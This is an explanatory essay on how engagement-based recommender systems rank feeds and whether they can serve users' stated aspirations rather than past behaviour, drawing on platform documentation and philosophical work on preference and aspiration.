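# Can predictive AI systems support users' stated aspirations rather than reflect past behaviour?

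## How recommenders learn from behaviour, and what an aspiration is

A recommender selects and orders items for a particular user, such as posts in a social media feed, films on a streaming service's front page or articles in a news app. Some recommend actions, such as exercises or ways of saving energy. Most large recommenders learn from behavioural signals, which are recorded actions such as clicks, likes, purchases and seconds of viewing that a company uses to infer what its users want. This works well for predicting what people will do next, but critics object that it also perpetuates past behaviour, and so serves people badly when they are trying to change. Whether a recommender could serve them better depends partly on engineering and partly on what it means to want something, since people often want a thing in one sense but not in another.

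### How a feed comes together

Platforms have mostly kept their code private, but in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced together the common design from company blogs, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents. They describe a four-stage pipeline, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes the same four stages.

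First, automated moderation filters remove items that break the platform's rules or flag them for a lower position later. Candidate generation then narrows the remaining items, which may number in the millions, to about 500 that might interest the user. This step has to be fast and fairly crude because it covers so many items. Ranking scores each candidate and sorts them by score. Re-ranking then adjusts the order to improve the list as a whole, because sorting by score alone can easily put ten posts about the same political dispute at the top.

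Candidate generation gets less attention than ranking, but it determines which items get ranked. X (2026), formerly Twitter, explains in the notes to its published code how it finds posts from accounts a user does not follow. One model turns the user's features and engagement history into a list of numbers, another turns each post into a similar list, and the posts whose numbers best match the user's go on to ranking. A post that fails to match never gets a ranking score, however well it might have suited the user.

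### The ranking score

Most of the personal tailoring happens at the ranking stage. In nearly every large system with public documentation, the core of the ranking score is a weighted sum of predictions:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Each P is a model's estimate of the probability that this user will take that action on seeing this item. Each w is a weight, which the company may set by hand or tune to raise some broader measure. A weight can be negative, so a post ranks lower if the user is likely to block its author. The sum usually includes other terms, such as a penalty for likely clickbait, which is why Thorburn and colleagues say that no real platform ranks by engagement alone.

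Platforms rarely publish their actual weights. In 2023 Twitter became the first major platform to publish its formula, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted. In August 2026 X released much more code, again with the weights, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post on that release, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, and minus 234 for reporting the post.

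The last figure is so large because the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts, and rare actions need large weights to have a noticeable effect on the score. Suppose the model gives a viewer a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. The like and the reply each add 0.05 to the score, and the report subtracts about 0.02. The system then makes further adjustments to the total. For example, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, so that one prolific account cannot fill the feed.

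The predictions come from other people's behaviour as well as the user's own. In collaborative filtering, a recommender uses patterns across users to offer each person what similar people chose. If viewers who watch the same celebrity clips as you also tend to watch talent-show auditions, auditions will rise in your feed even if you have never opened one.

These scores reward what is usually called engagement. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines engagement as behaviour that arises in the normal course of using a platform and that someone thinks correlates with value to the user, the platform or another party. This correlation is assumed, and the paper states that it will not hold in every case. The commercial reason for relying on engagement is stronger. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that when platforms compare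 engagement-ranked feeds with unranked ones, users with ranked feeds consistently spend more time on the service and are more likely to still be using it much later.

### Three places where the past gets in

Suppose a woman watches celebrity clips on her phone at night but says she wants to become someone who enjoys long history documentaries. In this simplified example, her video service ranks items only by the predicted probability that she will watch them if they appear. Based on her past behaviour, it estimates 0.60 for a celebrity clip and 0.20 for a documentary, so it ranks the clip first. Both predictions may be accurate.

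Her past can enter this system at three different points, and arguments about recommenders often run them together.

One is the input, the data a model uses to make a prediction. Her input is mostly a record of late-night clips. On X the main input is a user's engagement history, and the company reports that it has removed every hand-built feature from the system and that the model now infers relevance from that history.

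A recommender's training target is the quantity it learns to predict. In most feeds the target, like the input, is behaviour, such as whether a user will like a post, whether she will reply, or how long she will watch. But a model can also use behaviour to predict users' judgements. Stray and colleagues describe a method, common in the industry but little discussed outside it, in which a platform surveys a small fraction of its users and then trains a model to predict, from clicks and viewing time, how everybody else would answer. Facebook has asked whether individual posts were "worth your time", and YouTube asks viewers to rate earlier recommendations.

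The last is the ranking objective, which is whatever the ranking score actually rewards. The score may not use everything the model predicts. In X's August code, the model predicted whether a viewer would linger on a post at all, but that prediction had a weight of 0.0, while each predicted second of viewing had a weight of 0.004.

Whether a company changes the model's input or its target makes a practical difference. Suppose the woman types her wish about documentaries into the service, and the company feeds the text to the model as input but keeps the same target. The model then learns how people who type such things go on to behave. If most of them keep watching clips, the clip will still score close to 0.60, and her feed will look the same as before, though the company's forecast will be slightly better.

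Now suppose that the company adds a target instead: whether she would afterwards call an item worth her time. Say the model puts the chance of a yes at 0.30 for the clip and 0.70 for the documentary. Until the ranking score includes that prediction, again nothing moves. If the company gives it a weight of w, the clip scores 0.60 + 0.30w and the documentary 0.20 + 0.70w, and the documentary comes out ahead only when w is greater than 1. In other words, the company has to count her judgement for more than her viewing. (Some prototypes add a term for a user's written request to the same kind of sum.)

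Models that predict survey answers still learn from the past, because they are trained on answers people have already given about things they have already seen. Changing what a model predicts changes which past data it learns from. This may be a large improvement, but it does not make the model represent the person a user has yet to become.

### Four kinds of wanting

"She wants to watch history documentaries" could mean several things.

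At eleven at night, she feels drawn to the clip. That is a momentary want, and her click probably records it. Economists call a preference inferred from what someone does a revealed preference. A stated preference is one the person expresses in words, ratings or settings. Both labels describe the evidence for a want, not what sort of want it is.

An ideal preference is what she would ideally want to choose, rather than what she feels drawn to now. If someone asked her over breakfast which of the two she would like to watch that evening, she might well pick the documentary. Such preferences are about items, and a feed could partly meet hers the same night by putting the documentary first.

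The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires from second-order desires, which are desires about other desires. A smoker has a first-order desire for a cigarette and may also have a second-order desire not to want it. Similarly, the woman may wish that gossip did not attract her. Removing the clips from her feed might then help, even if nothing replaced them. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) bases its account of authenticity partly on Frankfurt's idea.

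An aspiration is an effort to acquire a value, taste or way of living that one does not yet fully have. Brown writes as if people who fail to follow their second-order desires thereby fail to realise their aspirations. That will often be true, but someone who wishes for years to be free of gossip and does nothing about it has a second-order desire without an aspiration. A person can also have an ideal preference without an aspiration. Someone who already loves documentaries but is too tired for them on weekdays has an ideal preference that her behaviour does not match, but she has no new taste to acquire.

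The woman who aspires is in an odder position than either of them. She does not yet reliably enjoy long documentaries, so she will skip many of them. We would expect the same skips from someone who is still learning to like documentaries and from someone who never will.

### Mistaken about her desires, or dissatisfied with her behaviour

In *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) gave an early full statement of this problem in recommender research. They complained that the field had turned behaviourist, with developers preferring clicks to ratings, judging their systems by experiments on user activity and seldom by asking people, and ignoring stated preferences that disagreed with behaviour.

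They accepted that learning from behaviour had worked. Behavioural data is far more plentiful than ratings and predicts future behaviour very well, and they cite Xavier Amatriain's view, based on his experience at Netflix and elsewhere, that implicit signals beat explicit ones "almost always". They were interested in the exceptions. One came from Neil Hunt's 2014 talk at the field's main conference. Netflix judged its recommender chiefly by whether people watched, and that measure could not distinguish viewers who got something out of the service from viewers who were addicted to it. Other cases were eating healthier food, using less energy and changing one's taste in music or film, which is similar to the example of the woman and her documentaries.

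Ekstrand and Willemsen see two possible explanations when a user's behaviour contradicts what she says she wants. She may not understand her own true desires, in which case a recommender does well to follow her behaviour and ignore her statements. Or she may be dissatisfied with her behaviour and want to change it, in which case recommendations based on her past actions will only reinforce it.

Suppose the woman is mistaken about what she wants. She likes the idea of being someone who watches documentaries about the Thirty Years' War, perhaps because her friends do, but she doesn't really want to spend her evenings that way. A service that relied on what she said would recommend documentaries that bore her. In that case, the 0.60 and the 0.20 are the best evidence of what she wants, better than her own account, and the service should rank the clip first.

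If she is dissatisfied, the same two numbers may be just as accurate but a poor guide to what to recommend, because they measure the strength of a habit she would like to weaken. Clips at the top of the feed are easy to watch, and each viewing adds to the record used to calculate the next score. The documentary is lower down, so she has few chances to watch it and add evidence in its favour. She needs recommendations that deliberately depart from her record.

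That does not have to mean a three-hour film tonight. Ekstrand and Willemsen draw on a psychological theory of behaviour change, the transtheoretical model, which divides a change of habit into five stages, from not yet thinking about it to keeping it up. A person at the start may need to become aware of the problem, one who is preparing may need a plan, and one who has already changed needs a recommender that avoids tempting her back. They also cite an energy-saving recommender by Alain Starke and colleagues, which places measures on a scale of difficulty and suggests those that fit a person's present ability. Turning off the lights on leaving a room is low on the scale, and buying an efficient washing machine is higher. For the woman, a similarly easy step might be a ten-minute film about a royal divorce.

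An aspiration can be sincere even when it differs from a person's present taste. Someone may be wrong to think she would enjoy a long documentary this evening, yet still want to become a person who would. We can then believe both what her behaviour shows about her present taste and what she says about the taste she wants to develop.

In both cases the log shows clips watched and documentaries skipped, and Ekstrand and Willemsen offer no test that would tell a developer which kind of user they have. They suggest asking users what they want and studying the gap between their answers and their behaviour. A company that discards stated preferences whenever they conflict with behaviour is in effect treating every such user as mistaken. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) instead calls for designs that focus on what people "prefer or aspire to over the long term", with surveys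 among the sources of data. A platform that followed this advice by always trusting survey answers over behaviour would run the opposite risk, of acting on the stated preferences of users who have misjudged themselves.

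## The argument that records of past behaviour cannot show who a person wants to become

Some critics hold that a log of clips watched and documentaries skipped could never show who the woman wants to become, however long the video service kept it. This claim goes further than asking platforms to survey their users more often. At least four arguments point towards it, and people often confuse them because each ends in a complaint about systems that rely on past behaviour. But they start from different premises. Some would show only that a person's behaviour does not establish which of her desires she endorses. Others, if sound, would show that a system built on prediction cannot help anyone to change, which is a much more serious objection.

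### One action, several possible desires

The oldest argument comes from economics. In two papers from the 1970s, Amartya Sen attacked the idea that economists can infer people's preferences from their choices alone. As Brown explains, Sen objected that people have desires an observer cannot see. Someone watching a smoker light a cigarette cannot tell whether he is enjoying a well-earned reward or ashamed of having bought another pack. Sen concluded that economists also need other evidence, including introspection and discussion.

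Brown applies this to social media feeds and combines it with Frankfurt's distinction between first-order and second-order desires. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The same action can come from different desires, and a person may endorse the desire behind it, reject it or not care either way.
2. A recommender that relies on engagement has a record of the action but not of the person's attitude to it.
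3. Therefore the recommender cannot tell from the action which desires the person endorses.

Suppose a man scrolls past one video and stops at another for twelve seconds. Their makers designed both to catch his attention, but only the second did, so the feed will probably show him more videos like it. Brown lists six things that might have happened.

| What happened | What the man would like to see next |
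|---|---|
| He generally enjoys videos like y | More videos like y |
| y caught his eye | He has no considered preference between the two kinds |
| y caught his eye, but he thinks such videos are a waste of time | Videos like x |
| y caught his eye, but he thinks both kinds are a waste of time | Some third kind of video |
| He wasn't watching, because his spouse was talking to him | The twelve seconds are no guide |
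| He hate-watched it | No more videos like y |

A longer record would rule out some of these. Spouses interrupt all sorts of videos, so the interruptions more or less cancel out over hundreds of viewings, and a man who hate-watches may reveal it in his comments. A longer record helps less when y merely caught his eye. Suppose one man doesn't mind seeing flashy videos and another thinks they waste his life. Both may stop for twelve seconds at every flashy video for years. Each viewing lets the company predict the next twelve seconds more confidently, but it doesn't help the company tell which man is watching.

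A whole career can be ambiguous in this way. Brown describes a lawyer who entered the profession to please her parents and deeply regrets it because she wants to be a painter. She still practises law every day. Her conduct suggests that she wants to be a lawyer, and in one sense she does.

The argument is weak because it considers only engagement. People also act on their second-order desires, often by making a temptation harder to reach, and those actions leave records too. Brown cites an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set limits on their own phone use that they could not easily override. Without being paid to, 78% of participants set limits that constrained them and kept them through the final weeks. Someone content with her phone use has little reason to do that. So behaviour can be evidence of what a person endorses, if a company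 looks at the right behaviour. The company still has to interpret that behaviour, since a parent might set a limit because a child borrows the phone. And a limit on clips shows what someone wants less of, but not what she wants instead.

Researchers are also trying to infer motives from more ordinary records. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) proposes an architecture for doing this from a person's recorded interactions. Any such inference needs an assumption about how people with a given motive tend to act, and in formal work on inferring goals from behaviour, the results depend heavily on which assumption the modeller makes.

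Brown goes further and concludes that current recommenders put people at odds with their second-order desires "by design". The six readings alone cannot support this, because they do not show how common each one is. If 95 of every 100 twelve-second viewings came from people who enjoyed the video and wanted more, the feed would serve most viewers well even though it could not tell those 95 from the other five. Brown also claims that behavioural signals correlate poorly with second-order desires, but that claim needs evidence about how often people reject what they watch.

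The argument still supports the modest conclusion that ordinary engagement does not prove a person endorses what she does, even when she does endorse it. If a company's feed perfectly matched what its users want on reflection, the company would still need evidence other than engagement to know that.

### A value the person does not yet have

The lawyer already wants to paint, and a sufficiently frank conversation would bring it out. The woman with the documentaries is in a different position, because she is trying to acquire a taste she lacks. This suggests an argument that has nothing to do with hidden desires:

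1. A record of someone's behaviour is evidence, at best, of the values she has held so far.
2. An aspirant is trying to acquire a value that she does not yet hold.
3. Therefore no record of the aspirant's behaviour contains the value she is seeking.

The philosopher Agnes Callard has done the most to work out what aspiration involves. Her main example is of two students in a music appreciation class, named Brad and Jane in Katsafanas (2019), *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*. Both want a good grade. Brad would happily get it without learning to appreciate music, but Jane would refuse any method that didn't also bring her closer to valuing music for its own sake. She doesn't yet value it that way, so she has to force herself through symphonies, perhaps by promising herself chocolate, and she cannot explain to her own satisfaction what she hopes to get from the class.

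Callard finds Jane's motive puzzling. If Jane said she listened because music is valuable in itself, she would be claiming a love of music she doesn't have, but listening for the grade is Brad's motive, not hers. In her chapter *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard proposes that someone like Jane acts on a special kind of reason, which she calls proleptic. One part of it, such as the grade or the chocolate, appeals to Jane as she is now, and the other reflects the person she is trying to be. Jane knows that her appreciation of music is defective and feels the need to improve it.

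L. A. Paul raises a related difficulty about what she calls transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent. A person cannot know beforehand what the new life will be like for her, and living it may change what she cares about, so she cannot choose sensibly just by imagining how much she will enjoy it. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, Paul still assumes that deliberation ends in a simple decision to be changed, after which the change follows its own course. Callard disagrees and treats becoming someone new as ongoing work by the person. Months of such work should leave many entries in a behavioural log, whereas a single decision might leave only one, such as enrolling in a class.

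If a recommender asked Jane what she wants instead of tracking her behaviour, her answer would also be incomplete. In *Beyond Words*, Ebels-Duggan (2017) argues that there are many values nobody could fully appreciate from a report of the reasons for them, without some direct experience of the thing itself. Jane could tell a music service that she wants to love symphonies, but not what there is to love in them. If the absence of that value from her record were enough to rule out using her behaviour, its absence from her stated aspirations would be nearly as strong an objection to using those.

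A recommender can be useful without the value, but it needs to know what Jane is trying to do. Nothing in the argument shows that it cannot learn this from her actions. Callard herself distinguishes the two students by what they would do. If the teacher handed out a crib sheet that guaranteed an A to anyone who memorised it, Brad would memorise it and go home, while Jane, if Callard is right about her, would go on listening.

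The two of them might look identical in a music service's ordinary log, since both play the assigned symphonies in the week before the exam. Few services offer anything like the crib sheet, but they could. A video service might put a four-minute summary of the Thirty Years' War next to the full documentary and see which one the woman picks on a free afternoon. One choice would prove little, because she may just be tired. If she kept passing over the summary and returning to films she had abandoned, we would have some reason to think she was trying to acquire the taste. These early efforts are evidence of an aspiration, and they appear long before the taste does.

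Several of Callard's critics think that the aspirant's present self is less mysterious than she suggests. One of them, Katsafanas, once detested running but wanted to enjoy it. He kept going for ordinary reasons: he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. As running grew easier, he found other things in it to enjoy, and eventually he loved it for itself. He had sufficient reason to run at each stage, although the reasons changed. He also doubts that Jane, who wants to love music, knows nothing of its value. She can say that music seems worthwhile and point to people she respects who love it. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another review, similarly complains that Callard appeals to two-faced reasons when she should appeal to a partial grasp of a reason.

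Who is right matters a good deal for a recommender. If aspirants are like Katsafanas on his early runs, what appeals to them now is a fair guide to where they are heading, and more of the same will help. If they are like Jane, what appeals to them now may be mostly props. A music service that learned from her record might find that she listens longer when she gets a reward, and start giving her badges for seven-day streaks. She would listen more but might not come any closer to loving music, and a model with listening time as its training target could not distinguish the two.

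People who have already made the change can supply information that Jane's own record lacks. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that someone making a large decision can rationally rely on such people. As Brown describes his view, a person wondering whether to have a child may reasonably look at how parenthood has turned out for people whose lives and personalities resemble hers. Although she cannot imagine what being a parent would be like for her, she can learn how often people like her are glad they had children. Paul disagrees, partly because someone who decides by such averages seems to have stopped choosing from her own point of view. Still, Pettigrew seems right about where the information might come from, and recommenders already do something he describes when they compare users with one another.

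A service that learns from people who have already changed faces two difficulties. First, those people may be poor judges of what they gave up. Bailey (2023), in *What must be lost*, argues that some changes in a person's emotional outlook put at risk her knowledge of what her earlier experiences were like, and make her lose her grasp of why she used to feel as she did. A woman who now spends her evenings with three-hour films may sincerely report that she misses nothing, because she has forgotten what was fun about the clips she used to watch. Second, the service needs examples of people who have made the change a user wants to make. Katsafanas observes that Callard's aspirants all pursue conventional goals with clear models to follow. A service could find thousands of people who learned to like documentaries, but would have nobody to learn from if a user were trying to value something that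 no one had valued before.

The argument is correct that a person's record may not contain the value she seeks. But the record may still contain evidence that she is seeking it, and a recommender may be able to learn from other people who she wants to become.

### Treating a person as one of a group

Learning from other people invites a different objection. The predictions in a feed are partly actuarial, meaning that they resemble an insurer's estimate of how often drivers of a certain age crash. In *Listening to Algorithms*, the philosopher Casey Doyle argues that there is something wrong with finding out about one's own mind in this way. As Brown reports the argument, it comes to this:

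1. Algorithms predict what a person thinks or wants from generalisations about groups to which she belongs.
2. What a person believes, desires and intends to do is up to her.
3. Therefore someone who simply accepts such a prediction has given up the job of making up her own mind.

Doyle's example is the Amazon Halo, a health band that estimated its wearers' emotions from their tone of voice. It would be odd to insist that you must be angry because your band classified your voice as angry. Doyle also draws on philosophers who object to predictive algorithms in criminal law because they fear "guilt by membership in a reference class". In both settings, people feel entitled to be exceptions to what is generally true of people like them.

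Anger is an awkward case for Doyle's argument because most of us don't decide to be angry. Intentions fit it better. Suppose the video service showed the woman that of 100 viewers with records like hers who tried to take up documentaries, 90 gave up within a month. She might conclude that she doesn't really want to watch them. That would be the kind of mistake Doyle has in mind, because the figure measures how often people persist, and she was supposed to be deciding whether to persist. Or she might believe the prediction without deferring to it, and take it as a warning to start with shorter films and arrange to watch them with a friend.

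Doyle limits the argument to cases of pure deference, where a person accepts the output without weighing it alongside her other evidence. Brown relies on that limit in reply, pointing out that people who notice a pattern in their recommendations often treat it as a question about themselves rather than an answer. Brown also uses Pettigrew's view to argue that actuarial reasoning about one's own life can be rational. A good music teacher also reasons about groups, and if she tells Jane that most beginners struggle with Bruckner and do better with Haydn, Jane has no reason to feel insulted.

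A feed differs from the health band and the teacher because the woman never sees the prediction, and the company acts on it for her. If she tells the service that she intends to start watching documentaries, and it keeps putting clips first because viewers like her rarely follow through, the company has deferred to the prediction on her behalf. It has treated her as typical of her group on the point where she asked to be an exception. That seems a fair complaint, although far less is at stake than in a criminal court, and she can still search for the film herself.

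She would also find it hard to contest the grouping, because to show that she differs from the others in her group, she needs to know who they are. Most people understand an insurer's categories, such as 23-year-old male drivers with one at-fault accident. A recommender derives its groupings from the data, and Brown notes that they may not match any recognised social category. A recent purchase of a novelty sweater may count for more than age or gender.

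This argument is a reason not to let a prediction settle what a person wants, and perhaps to tell her about the prediction. It gives no reason to think the prediction is false, and a company can still use predictions about groups to work out which first documentary a beginner is most likely to finish.

### Predictions that help to make themselves true

In *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil argues more broadly that big data processes "codify the past" and "do not invent the future". O'Neil once built models to predict what visitors to travel websites would do, but her book is mostly about weightier decisions on jobs, policing, credit and schools.

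O'Neil explained the idea to the writer Sarah LaBrie with an example about hiring. Roger Ailes left Fox News after two decades of what O'Neil calls systemic discrimination against women anchors. If the channel then tried to become fairer by handing its hiring to a machine-learning system, the system would learn from the Ailes years that women do not succeed at Fox News and would filter out the next woman who applied. We can add that the applicant would never get the chance to succeed there, so the channel would never collect the evidence that the system was wrong.

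Applied to a feed, the argument has one more step than the others:

1. A recommender predicts what people will do from what they have done, and orders items accordingly.
2. The order affects what they go on to do.
3. What they go on to do becomes the data for the next prediction.
4. Therefore the recommender tends to carry past behaviour forward, and its accuracy does not show that it ordered the items well.

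The effect can be large even when a person has no initial preference. Suppose the woman likes clips and documentaries equally and has a 50% chance of playing any item she notices. She always notices the item at the top of the screen, but she notices the one below it on only 20 evenings out of 100. If the service starts with the clip on top, after 100 evenings she will have played about 50 clips and 10 documentaries. A company that only counted plays would conclude that she prefers clips by five to one and keep the clip on top. If the documentary had started on top, the company would have concluded that she prefers documentaries by five to one.

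The loop in this example is a measurement error that engineers can correct by dividing each item's plays by the number of times she noticed it. This gives 50 out of 100 for the clip and 10 out of 20 for the documentary, so the apparent preference disappears. To make the correction, engineers have to estimate what she noticed, and they need to show her some documentaries to learn how often she plays them.

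Such corrections don't help if the recommendations change the woman herself. After a year of clips, she may have less patience for long films. The prediction that she prefers clips would then be true, and even the most careful measurement would confirm it. If the company asked her, she might even say she was happy with her feed. In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) call a system "performative" if its predictions steer the world towards some outcomes and away from others, and they argue that building one brings new responsibilities.

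Yet performativity works in any direction. If a year of clips can weaken her taste for documentaries, a year of well-chosen documentaries might strengthen it. *Performative Prediction* (2023) proposes judging predictive systems partly by how strongly they affect what they predict, which it treats as a measure of their power. It also notes that a firm can use predictions to pursue its own social or economic objectives. On this view, the loop between prediction and behaviour is a way to influence people, and it favours the past only when the company bases what it promotes on past behaviour.

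People can use a prediction to prevent the outcome it predicts. O'Neil suggested something like this to LaBrie when they discussed algorithms that estimate which prisoners will return to prison. She wanted people to ask why some are so much more likely to go back, and what support would make it less likely. Similarly, if a video service's model predicted that the woman would give up in the third week, the service could recommend something easier that week to help her continue. In her book, O'Neil follows the line about codifying the past with a call for people to build better values into their algorithms. Her complaint is best read as being about who chooses the aims, and it leaves room for predictive models that serve good ones.

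The loop is more damaging to the usual defence of recommenders, which Khosrowi and Beck (2026) set out and reject in *Like It or Not*. Much of the literature describes a recommender as estimating users' preferences and then picking items that are good for them. This assumes that people are better off the more their preferences are satisfied. Khosrowi and Beck argue that recommender research has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare relate, and that it relies on economic ideas that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have undermined.

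A company that uses the woman's log to claim that her feed is good for her has to make two inferences. It infers from her choice of the clip that she prefers clips, and from that preference that she is better off with them. The first inference is unreliable if she chose the clip because it was at the top, and the second is unreliable if she would rather not have the preference. If the feed itself produced the preference, the defence becomes circular, because the company is justifying its influence on her with tastes that its influence created.

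Common practice in the field partly supports Ekstrand and Willemsen's complaint about behaviourism. Ten years after they made it, *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) reports that most evaluations still treat behaviour as the true measure of whether users are satisfied. It also describes a growing body of work that rejects this approach, including one framework that measures how good users find their recommendations and how confident they feel in their decisions.

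Khosrowi and Beck argue that without a satisfactory theory of why a feed would improve people's lives, a company cannot use its users' clicks as proof that it is doing them good. The feed could still help them, just as willow bark helped people before chemists understood it. Khosrowi and Beck sketch a research programme across several disciplines to give recommenders a sounder basis, and do not propose abandoning them.

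### Whether a predictive model can favour change

A simple example counts against the critics' last and broadest claim, that prediction by its nature rules out change. Some people think the arguments about groups and self-fulfilling predictions show this.

Suppose the video service finds 2,000 subscribers who watch almost nothing but celebrity clips and say they would like to enjoy long documentaries. It randomly assigns them to two groups of 1,000. For several months, it recommends three-hour films to the first group and gradually longer films, starting at ten minutes, to the second. A year later, it asks everyone whether they now enjoy long documentaries, and 80 people in the first group say yes, compared with 240 in the second. A model trained to predict those answers would give a similar newcomer an 8% chance of success if they started with long films and a 24% chance if they started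 with short ones. A service that ranked films by this prediction would offer the woman the ten-minute film about a royal divorce.

The figures are invented, but the procedure is ordinary. The model learned only from past data, hardly any of it the woman's own, and it predicts a change in taste. Random assignment matters because people who chose to start with short films might have been more determined than the rest. Most of the newcomers would still fail, and those who said yes might be poor judges of what they had lost. Even so, the model would rank her changing above her staying as she is.

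Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare*, make the general case for redirecting prediction in this way. They point out that better accuracy does not automatically lead to better outcomes for people. They want machine learning to adopt a proper notion of social welfare from economics and use prediction, the field's strength, to promote it. Researchers have already trained recommenders on what people say they would ideally choose rather than on what they click, though this is a more modest target than a change in taste.

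Prediction is therefore compatible with change, but the example does not show which change to aim for. The service chose documentaries because its subscribers said they wanted to enjoy them. Given a different target, the same experiment would find the most effective way to turn documentary lovers into watchers of celebrity clips, and a company that earned more from clips might prefer that version. Behaviour can help to show which methods work, but ordinary engagement does not establish which change a person endorses. The company has to learn that in some other way, most obviously by asking her.

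## Whether stated aspirations are a better guide

Suppose the video service asks its subscribers what they would like to watch more of, and the woman types "long history documentaries". The company still has to decide how much weight to give this stated preference against several hundred evenings of clips. Her answer may partly reflect how the company asked the question, her friends' tastes or a mood she was in last spring. It may also describe what she wants poorly.

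### Answers that depend on the question

Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviewed two decades of experiments suggesting that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it. In one experiment, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked participants at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas to choose between two bets, each worth nine chips on average. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Participants chose the two about equally often. But when Slovic and Lichtenstein later asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the other one.

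Slovic's explanation is that people look mostly at the odds when choosing, but when naming a price they start from the most they could win and don't adjust far enough downwards. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran their own version of the experiment to discredit the finding, but the reversals persisted.

A later experiment by Irwin, Slovic and two colleagues is closer to the woman's case. They asked people to compare cleaner air with a better computer. Participants tended to choose the air but put a higher cash value on the computer, and 41% reversed their preference in this way. Slovic suggests that choosing makes people look for reasons, and that there are nobler reasons for wanting clean air. Similarly, if the service asks the woman whether she would like more documentaries or more celebrity clips, she can easily think of respectable reasons for picking documentaries. If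 it asked what she would pay to keep each of them, she might put a higher value on the clips.

These results don't give a company a reason to go back to its logs, because a choice between two thumbnails also depends on how the service presents them. Slovic avoids treating choices as people's true preferences and prices as the distortion. Some answers are also more stable than others. Economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where participants made similar decisions repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. A video service can't impose such penalties, which may have taught consistency more than self-knowledge. But it can ask the woman again after she has seen a few films, and it can vary the question. If she picks documentaries when she has to choose, and also gives them six hours out of ten when she divides up a week's viewing, her answer doesn't depend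 on the wording of one question.

When people are asked about their aspirations, the question's influence on the answer also matters less. Someone who is trying to acquire a value may not yet have a settled one to report. Brown imagines that his lawyer became frustrated with her career only when a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself in it, and that thinking about the question led her to want to paint. We wouldn't normally say that the colleague's question had made her wish to paint less reliable as evidence of her aspirations.

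Slovic quotes a proposal that people who design surveys on environmental values should work as architects rather than archaeologists, helping respondents to build "a defensible expression of value". He also discusses the philosopher MacLean, who saw a danger in this. A doctor who explains the available treatments helps to construct the patient's preference, and must do so consciously and without dominating the patient. A company that asks its subscribers who they want to become is in a similar position, but it has less training than a doctor and a stronger commercial interest.

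### Borrowed aims

The lawyer Brown describes had chosen her career to please her parents, so her working life was a misleading guide to what she most wanted. Her statements might have been just as misleading. At eighteen she would presumably have said that she wanted to be a lawyer, and a recommender relying on that statement would have offered courtroom dramas and advice on getting into law school. If she was spending her evenings looking at paintings, her behaviour would have been the better guide.

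But an aspiration can't be worthless just because it came from someone else, since most do. Jane, the music student, may want to love symphonies because people she respects love them. Brown himself thinks that people learn who they are largely through the advice of others. He describes a mother who tests her son's aim of becoming an oncologist against a detail of the job by asking how he would feel about breaking bad news to patients several times a month. A video service could do something similar by showing the woman twenty minutes of a typical documentary and asking if this was what she had in mind. If she still holds her aim after a few questions like that, it matters less where she got it.

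Brown also suggests that a recommender could ask a user's friends, with her consent, what it should show her. Friends sometimes notice what we miss. But people close to a user may answer with what they want for her, as the lawyer's parents might have done.

### Crude descriptions and old ones

On Callard's account, an aspirant only partly grasps the value she is seeking, so whatever she types will be crude. A woman who types "long history documentaries" may be thinking of one programme that a friend described, and may have been attracted by how absorbed the friend was. Her words fit a slow film about medieval farming, but also a six-hour series about tank battles. A service that matched them against its catalogue might recommend the series about tank battles, and she might conclude that documentaries weren't for her.

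The company can still learn from her sentence what she is aiming for, even if it learns little about how to get her there. Ekstrand and Willemsen accept that users might not know what they want, but point out that users can respond to ideas and say what they like or dislike. After an hour of tank battles, the woman could at least say that she disliked the narrator. Her description can improve along with her taste, provided the service lets her revise it and doesn't treat her first few skips as proof that she was never serious.

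If a user never revises the description of her aspirations, it becomes another record of the past. Suppose she writes in March that she wants to learn about history, but by November she has lost interest and taken up choral singing. A service that still puts documentaries first is serving interests she no longer has, which is the same complaint critics make about behavioural logs. The description may even stay out of date longer than a log would, because the log takes in new evidence every night and the description changes only when she edits it.

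The service could drop the goal after three months unless she renewed it, but it would still have to interpret her changes of mind. If she deletes the goal at eleven at night after falling asleep during her second film, she may have outgrown it or she may just be tired. The service could accept new goals at once but, before removing an old one, wait until the next morning and ask her again. People sometimes want this sort of friction, as the phone users showed when they set limits they couldn't easily override.

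### Who decides which self is better

Ekstrand and Willemsen ask whether a recommender is feeding users' "better or lesser selves", which assumes someone can tell the two apart. They also write that systems for changing behaviour need to predict what people should do to become "healthier, fitter, more sustainable, or culturally aware". Many people have some of these goals but may not want a video service to choose which ones to promote.

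*Faith in the Algorithm, Part 2* (2009) goes much further, proposing that recommenders evolve into "eudaemonic" systems, from the Greek word for flourishing, which would purposely orient people towards "life optima". One kind would look for signs of coming discontent and offer ways to deal with it in advance. Such a system would act for the woman's good before she had noticed a problem or asked for help.

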